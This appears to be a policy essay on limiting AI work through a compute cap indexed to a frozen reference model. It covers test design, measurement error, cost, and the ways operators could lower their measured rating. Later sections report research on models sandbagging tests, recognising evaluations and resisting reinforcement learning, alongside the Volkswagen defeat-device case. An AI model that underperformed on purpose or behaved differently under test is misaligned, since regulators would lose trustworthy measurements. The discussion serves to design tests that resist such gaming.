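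Measurements may become less reliable for the abilities that matter here, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Companies might also deliberately make their models underperform. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to detect this by fine-tuning models on AI research tasks, and by having AI auditors check the company's research for signs that it trained a model to underperform.

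An age limit avoids most of these problems because a training run leaves dated records. The law would still have to specify whether further fine-tuning restarts the nine months. An age limit also lets the capability ceiling rise, because the permitted models improve as fast as the best models did nine months earlier.

A delay of this kind would also give outsiders time to find problems, because models would normally reach the public before they took part in research. It would postpone the point at which an AI capable of sabotaging research, or of aligning its successor to itself, had the opportunity to do so. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that, compared with minimum compute shares, the rule would allow faster progress while models are weak and slower progress once they are strong, when time is more valuable. However, auditors would have to judge whether a model's work counts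 as AI research, which the group thinks is feasible with some trial and error.

It treats all of these measures as substitutes for measuring risk directly. Ideally, outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk each company poses, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which the group admits is enormously high by the standards of aviation. That would reward companies for choosing safer methods, not just slower ones. But the estimates would be subjective, companies would press the assessors for favourable results, and a hostile government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. A test result is harder to manipulate, whether it is a loss, an index score or a rating in reference units.

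### Limiting quality and limiting work

Like any ceiling on quality, these schemes don't limit how much work a permitted model does. Under the nine-month rule, for instance, a company could use all its computing capacity to run copies of last year's model. If that model can already do most research tasks, the number of copies could matter more than the nine months. A reference-unit cap would prevent this, but would let the operator switch to a better model as soon as one existed.

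Two lessons carry over to a law that combines the two kinds of limit. Whoever runs the tests should own them, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's private test sets can't support a common limit. Testers should also check whether effort is shifting to what the test leaves out, which is reinforcement learning under a loss limit and would be tasks outside the basket under an output cap. An operator can become far more efficient at those tasks without losing any of its allowance.

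A cap in reference units would also have an overhang problem, because it would leave chips idle. In the earlier example, the operator of the newer system had to leave two thirds of its former compute unused. If the authority lifted the cap, the operator could triple its output as soon as it switched those chips back on. With an efficiency ratio of 9, output could rise ninefold. An unused algorithm might take months to turn into a trained model, whereas the chips would be ready at once. An authority that wanted to loosen an output cap would therefore have to do it in small steps, or make operators get rid of their surplus chips first.

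## Testing a system against the reference model

In the running example, the newer system's compute allowance was based on one clean measurement of 300 accepted tasks an hour on 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A real authority would have to obtain that number for a system it didn't build, from an operator that would get a larger allowance if the number were low.

The best procedure to copy is MLPerf Inference, a set of tests run by the industry group MLCommons and the source of Nvidia's claimed 2.7-fold software gain. Each test fixes a model, a dataset and an accuracy target, and companies report how fast their machines complete it. According to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a record 30 organisations submitted results to the latest round, v6.1, which MLCommons released on 16 September 2026.

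MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* describes two divisions. In the closed division, everyone must run the same model as the reference implementation, so differences in results come from hardware and software. The open division allows a different model or retraining. A reference-unit test resembles the open division because the operator uses its own model. But many of MLPerf's strictest checks assume a common model, and Digital Matters advises buyers to compare vendors only on closed results. MLPerf's rules would need changes before they suited a cap.

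### Freezing the unit

The authority has to keep the reference model's weights, software and hardware, a record of its settings and numerical precision, and enough spare chips to rerun it for years. It should also publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them.

The same weights can perform quite differently depending on who serves them. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 commercial services running open-weight models with copies the company hosted itself, and 24 services scored statistically lower. Providers store the weights in fewer bits (quantisation), rewrite low-level code and cap the length of answers to save money, and some introduce bugs. MLCommons' *Submission Guidelines* for MLPerf let closed entries quantise the weights if they keep at least 99% or 99.9% of the reference accuracy. That tolerance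 is fine for comparing chips, but a quantised copy usually runs faster, so a reference unit must be defined by one exact version of the model.

An open-weight reference model is easier to audit. Operators, courts and foreign inspectors can rerun it to check the unit, and its developer can't withdraw or quietly change it. The authority can also run secret test tasks on its own machines instead of sending them to the developer. One candidate is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which MLPerf already uses. It has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token.

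An open reference model has drawbacks. Operators can study it at leisure and find the tasks on which it does unusually well, which helps anyone who wants to distort the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months to a year, so an open reference model would start out further behind and need replacing sooner. Nobody can take back weights once they are public, so the authority should pick a model that is already available rather than press a developer to release one.

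### Setting the standard and the time limit

Next, the authority draws tasks from a secret pool, perhaps 200 for each group in the basket. The AI Futures Project likewise wants official capability measurements to include private benchmarks. The answer keys also need careful checking. Artificial Analysis corrected the keys for two questions in one of its tests and warns that raw scores from before and after the update aren't directly comparable. Under a cap, any operator certified with a faulty key could appeal.

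For the quality standard and time limit, the rules that MLCommons (2026) wrote for gpt-oss-120b in the previous round, v6.0, are a useful pattern:

| Requirement | Threshold |
|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 82.92% correct, 8 runs per question |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 74.95% correct, 5 runs per question |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 84.68% correct, 3 runs per question |
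| Ordinary server use | First token within 3 seconds in 99% of requests, then at most 80 milliseconds per token |
| Interactive use | First token within 2 seconds in 99% of requests, then at most 15 milliseconds per token |

MLPerf tests the model's accuracy on the hard questions at high reasoning effort, but measures its speed at low effort while it summarises medical articles. A company could tune one configuration to be accurate and another to be fast. Two compliance tests guard against this. TEST07 repeats the GPQA-Diamond questions in the configuration used for the speed run. TEST09 requires the average length of the timed outputs to be within 10% of the reference implementation's, so that a company can't gain speed by writing shorter summaries.

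TEST09 is not meaningful when the models differ, because a better model may legitimately need only a fifth as many tokens. A simpler safeguard for a rating test is to grade the same runs it times, so that a fast but inaccurate configuration produces few accepted tasks.

### Running the operator's system

Testers run the full system as the operator uses it, including its tools, its serving software and the program that lets the model act in steps. They add up the rated speed of every chip involved, including those that run helper models. MLPerf measures the entire machine's electrical power at the wall, and testers could use a similar reading to detect chips the operator left out of the count.

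Tests for a cap should drop some MLPerf restrictions. In speculative decoding, a small helper model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in one pass. For its interactive DeepSeek-R1 test, MLCommons prescribes the helper and forbids submitters to retrain or quantise it, which keeps the comparison between machines fair. An operator under a cap would use the best helper it had, so the testers should use it too.

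The load matters a great deal. Serving software groups requests together, so a busy machine gets more work out of each chip than a quiet one, but each request takes longer. Suppose the newer system runs different numbers of agents at once on the same hardware, with a time limit of ten minutes per task:

| Agents at once | Correct tasks per hour | Minutes per task | Rating | Conversion factor, in FLOP/s per unit |
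|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 2 | 6 | 8.3 × 10^14 |
| 16 | 240 | 4 | 12 | 4.2 × 10^14 |
| 40 | 300 | 8 | 15 | 3.3 × 10^14 |
| 64 | 330 | 11.6 | 0, because every task is late | None |

If an operator could choose the load for the test, it would ask for four agents per machine. Under a cap of 1,000 units, its allowance would then be 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. It could later switch to 40 agents per machine and deliver 2,500 units with the same allowance. The authority should therefore use the lowest conversion factor it finds at any load that meets the time limit.

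MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints*, a newer benchmark for AI services, already plots throughput against the number of simultaneous clients. NVIDIA (2026) used it to compare two of its machines running the model Kimi K3, with each user getting at least 50 tokens a second on average. The older machine, with 48 chips, handled 48 requests at once. The newer one, with 32 chips, handled 1,024 and delivered about 11 times as many tokens per kilowatt. A lower minimum speed would presumably have let the older machine handle many more requests and narrowed the gap, so the choice of minimum can change a system's rating even when the system stays the same.

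The agent-traffic test in Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* keeps every simulated agent active for the whole test phase. An authority should do the same, because a short burst could miss the queues and memory shortages of a full working day. It should also choose the configurations itself. The Decoder points out that the v6.0 results are only partly comparable because chipmakers picked different systems, models and scenarios.

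Testers looking for dangerous abilities try to elicit a model's best performance almost regardless of compute, but a rating depends on the most accepted tasks a system can produce per operation. Suppose a system passes 60% of tasks at high reasoning effort and 50% at low effort, which uses a quarter of the compute. Low effort produces more than three times as many accepted tasks per operation, so an operator seeking a large allowance would submit the high-effort version to get a lower rating. Testers therefore have to try low-effort settings as well as high-effort ones. They also have to watch for systems that underperform on purpose, which the next section covers.

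The reference model gets no such help after the authority freezes it, not even a better prompt.

### Long agent tasks

MLPerf's largest gap is in long agent tasks. Round v6.1 added a coding agent, but only for small local machines, and it tests accuracy and speed separately. MLPerf Endpoints fills more of this gap with a workload of more than 900 sessions and 30,000 turns of software and office work, described in *Workato co-builds the first MLPerf Enterprise Agentic Inference Benchmark* (Xu, 2026). The benchmark checks accuracy at three levels so that a system can't win by cutting its answers short. NVIDIA reports that the median input length grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by response 300.

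Even so, these benchmarks mainly measure how well a machine serves an agent, rather than how much the agent gets done. MLPerf Endpoints checks the model's tool calls against reference values during its speed runs, and uses separate runs on SWE-bench Verified to test whether the model can fix software bugs. AgentX, from SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, replays the structure of real coding sessions and measures the speed and cost of serving each call to the model.

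A replay has a fixed number of turns. If the operator's model would fix a bug in 30 turns where the original session took 300, it might need a tenth of the compute, but a replay would still run all 300 turns. A rating test therefore has to run each task live, from the first instruction to the final check.

Live tasks are harder to repeat. Two runs can take different routes, and any website or program that the agent uses may have changed since the last test. The authority would also have to freeze those websites and programs and run every test in a sealed copy of them. Long tasks also make testing slow. If the reference model needs eight hours per task, one copy of it would take about 67 days to finish 200 tasks, though 200 copies running in parallel could finish in a working day.

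### How precise would a rating be?

Suppose the reference model and the operator's system each attempt 200 tasks and succeed on about half, and the timing is exact. The chance involved in drawing tasks and running the models still makes the ratio of their outputs uncertain. With n tasks and success rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of its logarithm is roughly:

√[(1 − p₁)/(n p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n p₂)] = √(0.005 + 0.005) = 0.10

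The 95% range is 0.82 to 1.22 times the measured ratio (e^(−0.196) to e^(0.196)). This is about ±20%, or about two months of progress if efficiency triples every year.

Giving both systems the same tasks narrows the range, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Two unrelated systems with 50% success rates would both pass or both fail on half of the tasks. The right-hand column assumes that they agree on three quarters:

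| Number of tasks | 95% range with separate tasks | 95% range with the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.82–1.22 | 0.87–1.15 |
| 800 | 0.91–1.10 | 0.93–1.07 |
| 2,000 | 0.94–1.06 | 0.96–1.04 |

Many newer systems will succeed far more often than the reference model. Most of the error then comes from the reference model's result, which the authority can measure thoroughly in advance. If the reference model succeeds on 50% of 2,000 tasks and the newer system succeeds on 95% of 200 tasks, the range is 0.95 to 1.06.

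Repeated runs also help. When Artificial Analysis raised the number of runs per question on a long-document test from 10 to 25, the average 95% interval shrank from ±4.7 to ±2.6 points, though better grading may account for some of that. But repeated runs can't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks, and sampling is probably not the largest source of error. In the load example, testing with 4 agents instead of 40 changed the conversion factor 2.5-fold.

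### Which end of the range sets the allowance?

If the measured efficiency ratio is 3, the ±20% range runs from about 2.5 to 3.7. Under a cap of 1,000 units, the authority could choose any of these allowances:

| Ratio used | Compute allowance, in FLOP/s | Units delivered if the true ratio is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Low end, 2.5 | 4.1 × 10^17 | 1,220 |
| Measured value, 3 | 3.3 × 10^17 | 1,000 |
| High end, 3.7 | 2.7 × 10^17 | 820 |

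Using the low end would reward imprecise tests, because a wider range would mean a larger allowance. With the measured value, random errors would roughly cancel across many operators, but an operator could test ten equally efficient versions of its system and deploy the one with the luckiest result, which would raise its allowance by about 16% on average.

The high end of the range is the best choice for a safety limit. The true ratio would exceed it in only about one test in 40, and an operator that wanted more compute could pay to be tested on more tasks. With 800 shared tasks, the precaution reduces the operator's output by about 7% instead of 18%. That loss still matters, and it is greatest for small operators that can't afford a long test.

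The authority would then certify a conversion factor for a named combination of model, software and chips, together with the range, the loads tested and an expiry date. Inspectors would compare the operator's FLOP/s with a fixed number, so nobody would have to argue about sampling error to decide whether the operator broke the law. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the certified system is the one in use, which is a problem for enforcement.

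A certificate should expire even if the operator doesn't change the system, because people find better ways to use an existing model. If better prompts and working methods raised the model's output by 50% a year, its output would grow 22% in six months, as much as the sampling error in a 200-task test. Six months seems a sensible starting point for the certificate's term.

Operators update their serving software too often for a full test after every update to be practical. If the weights and settings stay the same, though, testers could rerun a small sample to check that quality hasn't changed and then measure only the speed. The speed measurement wouldn't need many tasks, since speed varies less from run to run than success does.

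### What a test would cost

The computing for a test can be cheap. The newer system in the example completes 200 accepted tasks in 40 minutes on hardware equal to about five H100s. But Gundlach and colleagues note that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. At that price, 200 tasks would cost $600,000, and testing at four loads would cost $2.4 million. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the total cost of running benchmarks has stayed flat or risen, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. They want evaluators to publish these costs, and a testing authority would have to record the compute anyway.

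Good tasks are expensive too. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) values its benchmark's dataset at $3 million. That dataset is public, whereas an authority would have to keep its tasks secret and replace any that operators had seen.

The law could spare small operators most of the burden of testing by offering a default conversion factor, equal to that of the most efficient system certified so far. An operator far below its cap could accept the default and skip the test, while a large operator would pay for a test if it expected a more favorable factor.

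### Who could run it

MLPerf relies partly on its participants to check each other's work. MLCommons requires submitters to provide source code for replication and inspection, and a review committee oversees publication. Under a cap, rival operators would also have a motive to look for errors, since an understated rating gives a competitor more compute. But no AI company would hand its weights and serving code to a competitor, so the testers have to be independent.

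The European Commission has the strongest existing powers. Under the EU AI Act, it can evaluate general-purpose models, demand access through an interface or to source code, appoint independent experts, and fine companies that refuse. These powers are for checking compliance and investigating systemic risks, and it is doubtful whether they extend to timing a company's serving software on its own chips. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested leading models under voluntary agreements. Independent evaluators such as METR depend on the access companies grant them.

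A cap could avoid some of this by giving untested operators only the default allowance. Operators who wanted more would then have a reason to seek a certificate, and the authority wouldn't have to force anyone to take a test. Once an operator applied, testers would still need a week or two of roughly the employee-level access that the AI Futures Project wants for outside assessors.

The operator's weights shouldn't leave its premises, and the operator shouldn't be able to copy the test tasks, because it could train its system on them. Testers could bring the tasks to an isolated part of the operator's data centre, cut that part's outside connections during the test, and have the logs sealed in case of a later dispute.

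The test result is commercially sensitive because competitors could use the conversion factor to work out how much compute a company needs per task. Anyone who knows the cap can calculate that factor from the operator's allowance. The AI Futures Project addresses a similar problem in its plan to make companies publish safety research. Companies could apply for redactions, while auditors kept access to the full records. A testing authority could likewise publish allowances only in steps of, say, 25%. This would hide small differences between rivals, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to notice if the authority had favoured one of them.

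## How operators could lower their measured rating

On a public leaderboard, a developer wants its model to look as good as possible. Under a cap in reference units, an operator wants its own system to look inefficient and the reference model to look productive. The formulas for the rating, the conversion factor and the allowance combine into one that shows why:

compute allowance = cap in reference units × FLOP/s used in the test × reference unit ÷ the system's accepted tasks per hour

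In the running example, one copy of the reference model completes 20 accepted tasks an hour, and the newer system completes 300 an hour on 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The cap is 1,000 reference units. The last column below counts true units, each equal to 20 accepted tasks an hour.

| What the testers record | Reference copy, tasks per hour | Newer system, tasks per hour | Compute allowance, in FLOP/s | Units the operator can really deliver |
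|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true output of both | 20 | 300 | 3.3 × 10^17 | 1,000 |
| Half the newer system's output | 20 | 150 | 6.7 × 10^17 | 2,000 |
| One and a half times the reference model's output | 30 | 300 | 5.0 × 10^17 | 1,500 |
| Both errors | 30 | 150 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 3,000 |

With both errors, the operator gets the same 10^18 FLOP/s as under the raw compute cap, so indexing makes no difference to the limit.

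An operator that understates its own system's rating gains at the expense of its rivals, who therefore have a motive to report it. An overstated reference unit raises every operator's allowance in the same proportion, so nobody in the industry has a reason to object. The authority measures the reference unit only when it freezes the reference model, adds tasks or rebases the scale. This gives operators few chances to distort the measurement, but an error can last for years.

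### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently under test. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market in 2006. They found that they couldn't meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides and still attract enough buyers, so they wrote software that recognised the official laboratory test, which follows a published driving pattern. The cars met the standard during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount on the road. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States.

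Two routine testing programmes missed Volkswagen's emissions fraud for years. Manufacturers had to retest cars already in use, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*).

The discovery began with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental research group, which had heard that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted far more on the road. It hired researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from American diesels during real driving. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen exceeded the standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. A BMW diesel met its targets, which made it hard to blame diesel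 technology in general.

The university published its results in 2014. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees gave regulators data that suggested innocent mechanical faults. The company confessed in September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* from California's air regulator, CARB.

The EPA would have found nothing by running more laboratory tests of the same sort. An AI authority has the same problem if it tests every system in an isolated part of the data centre with the outside connections cut. The isolation protects the secret tasks, but it also makes the test easy for the model and the software around it to recognise.

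Testers could come closest to a road test by buying the operator's service through ordinary customer accounts and submitting test tasks unannounced. If the system passes 95% of them for a paying customer but passed only 60% of similar tasks in the official test, the official result is suspect. The operator's logs would then contain those tasks, so testers could use each one only once. A customer also sees the quality, speed and price of the work but not the FLOP/s behind it, whereas the university's portable equipment measured the pollutant itself. Test purchases also can't reach systems that a company uses only internally, for instance to do AI research, the use that an output cap fits best.

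### Sandbagging by the operator

Sandbagging means performing below true ability on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest evidence on an operator that does this deliberately. It describes a contest between two teams of researchers. The first team prepared five models, two of which scored well below their ability on some tests, and the second team had to identify those two.

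The second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but it classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the sandbaggers and labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it identified the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly.

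Fine-tuning a model on a single worked solution from a test stood out because it restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The team ran out of time to try this on tasks that involve tools, which would make up much of a realistic task basket, so it learned about the second model only after the contest. But the same fine-tuning also raised some honest models' scores, in one case by 10 percentage points on a version of GPQA-Diamond, so a jump in the score doesn't prove cheating.

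To set the right conversion factor, testers need to undo sandbagging, but they don't need to prove it happened. They can fine-tune every system on a few worked solutions, test it before and after, and use the more efficient result. The AI Futures Project's confidence in fine-tuning therefore looks justified for setting allowances, though less so for proving that an operator sandbagged. An honest operator would lose a little under this method. If fine-tuning raised its system's success rate from 50% to 60% at the same speed, its allowance would fall by a sixth, but it could recover the lost output by deploying the fine-tuned version.

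It is uncertain how far these results extend. Taylor and colleagues trained both sandbaggers from the same base model, and warn that models trained to underperform may be easier to restore than models that come to underperform without such training. The type of retraining used to restore ability also matters. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that models trained to underperform could resist reinforcement learning, though fine-tuning on example solutions quickly recovered the ability. Probes that monitor a model's internal activity are less dependable. They vary from model to model and generalise poorly between types of deception, according to the literature review in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

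A bigger gap is that Taylor and colleagues measured accuracy, while a rating also depends on compute. A system that solves every task but uses twice the necessary compute gets half the rating it should, and long reasoning alone isn't suspicious. Testers could check whether the system does equally well with less compute. They could also fine-tune it on short solutions, but it's unknown whether that would remove deliberate waste.

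### Models that recognise tests

A model might also sandbag without its operator's knowledge. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) describes a theoretical setting in which a rational agent does best by underperforming on a test. A real model would have to recognise that it was being tested, which current models do fairly well.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-source families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

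These scores show what a model can do when asked. Models seem to raise the subject much less often unprompted, though this varies. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the exchange as a test in fewer than 5% of their written reasoning traces in every condition. But Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over the course of its training. They regard such figures as a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in writing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this with its finding that simple probes could tell test prompts from real ones by the internal activity of all six models it examined.

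It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two differing results. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often models took covert actions. In the other, doing so had at most a small effect on open-weight reasoning models' answers, which matter more for a rating. Another experiment, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition.

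For now, sandbagging by the model is probably a smaller threat to a rating than sandbagging by the operator, who has an obvious motive. The model would need a reason to want its operator to have more compute. But a model could still leave testers unable to certify anything. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. In that situation, an authority could apply the default conversion factor for untested systems, which would give the operator a strong reason to help the testers get a clear result.

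### Getting better at everything except the test

An operator can keep its rating low without underperforming on the test by improving only at tasks the test doesn't cover. Suppose the basket contains only software and research tasks, and the operator triples its efficiency at reviewing contracts. Its rating stays the same, so it keeps its whole allowance and reviews three times as many contracts.

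Developers can target improvements this narrowly. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, selected training documents whose vocabulary resembled that of seven commonsense tests. They trained 1.34-billion-parameter models from scratch on 70 billion tokens each, keeping between 20% and 100% of the available documents. With documents from the web collection DCLM, the average score on the seven tests rose each time the selection became stricter. The average on four other tests showed no such trend.

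A developer competing on a leaderboard would use that technique to raise its test score, but under a cap it would use it only on the tasks it sells. Speed gains can also be limited to particular tasks. Kim and colleagues also tested helper models for speculative decoding, and giving each prompt to the helper whose training text most resembled it produced text faster than using one general helper. An operator could train helpers for its customers' most common jobs and speed those up without changing its test result.

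Rating a system by its most efficient group of tasks also helps against a related trick, underperforming in only some groups. Suppose a system's true efficiency ratio is 3 in each of ten groups, and the operator halves the measured ratio in nine of them. The harmonic mean would fall to about 1.6, which would nearly double the allowance, but the maximum would still be 3. The rule doesn't help if the operator underperforms equally in every group, and it can't detect efficiency on tasks outside the basket.

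To check whether the test reflects daily operation, inspectors have to sample real work. They could draw jobs at random from the operator's records, run them on the certified system and the reference model, and compare the results with the test. The most common kinds of work could then enter the next basket of test tasks. An easier check is to compare the compute that similar jobs use in the test and in daily operation. If compute per job typically varies by a factor of three, 200 jobs from each side would give the difference to within about ±24% at 95% confidence. That is enough to detect a twofold difference but not a 10% one.

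Real jobs are harder to grade than test tasks because they have no answer key. They also contain customers' confidential material, so inspectors would probably have to grade them on the operator's premises. A sample of last month's jobs may also be out of date, because an operator can move its capacity to new work in a day.

### A reference model that looks too good

Public test tasks often end up in training data, and under a cap the resulting measurement error can benefit the operator. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash already knew the benchmark's software bugs. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

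Memorized test tasks, which inflate the newest model's score on a leaderboard, could inflate the reference model's score in a rating test. If the frozen reference model had seen the tasks and the operator's system had not, the reference unit would be too large and every allowance too generous. An operator could cause this by removing the public test tasks from its training data, which evaluators normally regard as good practice.

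The remedy is to write the tasks after the reference model's training has ended, keep them secret and replace them regularly. OpenAI also recommends privately written tasks, but calls them resource-intensive. Good tasks are also hard to write. OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Tasks can also become easy quickly. Frontier models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

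A broken task that rejects every correct solution does not distort a rating, because both systems fail it and the ratio between them stays the same. Tasks that accept poor work, however, favour the weaker system. OpenAI's human reviewers named inadequate tests as the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Suppose that such tasks accept any attempt, and that on the sound ones the reference model succeeds half the time and an equally fast newer system 95% of the time. Careless task-writing alone would then make the newer system's advantage appear to be 1.75 instead of 1.9, which adds 9% to its allowance.

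Operators could also tune the reference model's software, before the authority freezes it, to run faster on the test tasks but not on other work. If the reference copy then completes 30 test tasks an hour when its speed on other work corresponds to 20, every allowance is 50% larger than it should be. General improvements made before the freeze are harmless, because they only make the unit larger and legislators can set the number of units to match.

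An authority can prevent most of this by freezing the software before writing the tasks, and it would have to do the same at every rebasing. Even if the tasks are secret, operators can learn what kinds of work an open reference model does unusually well and lobby publicly for a basket with more of it. All operators would benefit from that change, so independent researchers would have to argue against it.

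### Weaker configurations and late upgrades

An operator could also submit a configuration that it doesn't intend to use much. In the earlier example of high and low reasoning effort, an operator that certified the high setting and ran the low one could deliver 3,300 units under a cap of 1,000.

Even testers who look for the most efficient setting themselves will miss some efficiency, because the operator knows its system better. Published prices offer an easy second check. Gundlach and colleagues used them to estimate efficiency across the industry, and an authority could do the same for one company. If an operator's price per task falls by two thirds while its certified efficiency stays the same, the operator should explain why. The cut may reflect lower margins or cheaper chips, so it could justify a new test but not a fine. A company that goes public would also find it harder to hide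 efficiency from testers, because it would want to advertise that efficiency to investors.

Improvement after certification is harder to prevent, because much of it comes from legitimate changes such as better prompts. If a system's output per operation tripled every year, an operator with a 1,000-unit cap and a six-month certificate would deliver 1,730 units by the end of the term, and about 1,330 on average. An operator could also deliberately delay improvements until after its test. If it held back a new set of tools that raised output by 50% and released them the day after the test, it would deliver at least 1,500 units for the next six months.

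Retests at random dates would remove most of the benefit of holding back an upgrade until after a test. If retests came every six months on average, an operator that held one back would go without it for an unknown period and might face another retest soon after releasing it. The law could also require operators to declare improvements that are ready but not yet in use. Operators would argue about what counts as ready, and an inspector without access to their internal plans would find it hard to contradict them.

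In 2014 Volkswagen also improved its cheating software and installed the new version in cars that had already been certified. It told regulators the updates were meant to improve durability and emissions. An AI operator can update its system far more easily than a carmaker can, so a declared list of updates is of little use unless inspectors can compare it with what is running.

### What penalties can't reach

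Most of these distortions have a fraudulent form and a lawful one:

| Distortion | Fraud | Lawful optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | Training a system to do worse on test tasks | Not training it for those tasks |
| Work outside the basket | Hiding what the system is used for | Improving only the work that customers buy |
| A flattering reference model | Getting hold of secret tasks and tuning the software to them | Arguing for tasks that suit the model |
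| A weaker configuration | Declaring a configuration that the operator never uses | Declaring the least efficient one that it really sells |
| Late improvement | Installing new weights without declaring them | Holding back an upgrade until after the test |

Penalties deter the methods in the first column only if operators expect the authority to catch them. If it catches one cheat in four, the fine has to exceed four times the profit. Volkswagen's scheme lasted nearly ten years, although it eventually cost the company about $20 billion in the United States, counting two earlier settlements that the Department of Justice mentions, or roughly $34,000 per car.

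Besides imposing a fine, an authority could make an operator offset its excess output by running below its cap. A company that had delivered 2,000 units for a year under a cap of 1,000, for example, would have to run at 500 units for the next two years.

Europe's official figures for cars' carbon dioxide emissions show how far lawful optimisation can go. ICCT (2016) found that average emissions on the road exceeded the official values by about 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2015, so drivers saw less than half of the improvement shown in the official figures over that period. The gap grew especially fast after 2007–2008, when several countries began to tax cars by their official emissions and the EU set a mandatory limit. ICCT (2013) stressed that nothing in its analysis suggested that manufacturers had done anything illegal. *From Laboratory to Road* (ICCT, 2015) attributed more than half of the gap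 to tolerances in the laboratory procedure, such as how long manufacturers may run in a car before its test. Chip designers respond similarly to legal thresholds, by designing products that fall just inside the limit.

A better test helps only for a time. The EU introduced a more realistic car emissions test in 2017, and the gap between official and real-world emissions shrank. Five years later it had widened again, by 80%, according to Clean Energy Wire (2024). An AI authority should expect each new test basket to lose accuracy too, and probably faster, since operators can change their systems within weeks.

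Strict enforcement seems to slow the process. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road International* (2017) compared several countries and found that the gap grew relatively little in the United States, which fined manufacturers for misstating fuel economy, and most in the EU, which had no central authority that could impose such fines. The comparison can't prove that the fines made the difference, and US enforcement didn't stop Volkswagen from selling 590,000 cars with defeat devices there.

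The United States also multiplies its laboratory results by a factor that brings them closer to real driving. An AI authority could adjust ratings in the same way. If samples of real work showed that systems delivered on average 20% more per operation in use than in the test, it would cut every allowance by a sixth. A single factor would be unfair, because operators with honest ratings would lose compute while those that had lowered their ratings most would keep part of their gain. A separate factor for each operator would be fairer, but the authority would need a good sample from every one. Operators would then try to distort the samples too, though they would have to change how they do paid work to do so.

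## How export controls on computers defined performance

The United States and its allies have restricted exports of powerful computers for decades, so their officials have had to define performance in law. They could calculate a rating from a machine's published specifications or measure one by running a benchmark, and an AI authority would have the same choice. Advisers to the US government examined benchmarks in 1988 and again in 2000, but the rules continued to use formulas.

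| Metric | In US rules | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) | 1991–2006 | Operations of all kinds, with longer numbers counting for more |
| Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) | From 2006 | 64-bit floating-point operations, weighted by type of processor |
| Total Processing Performance (TPP) | From 2022, under that name from 2023 | Operations multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits |

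### Counting theoretical operations

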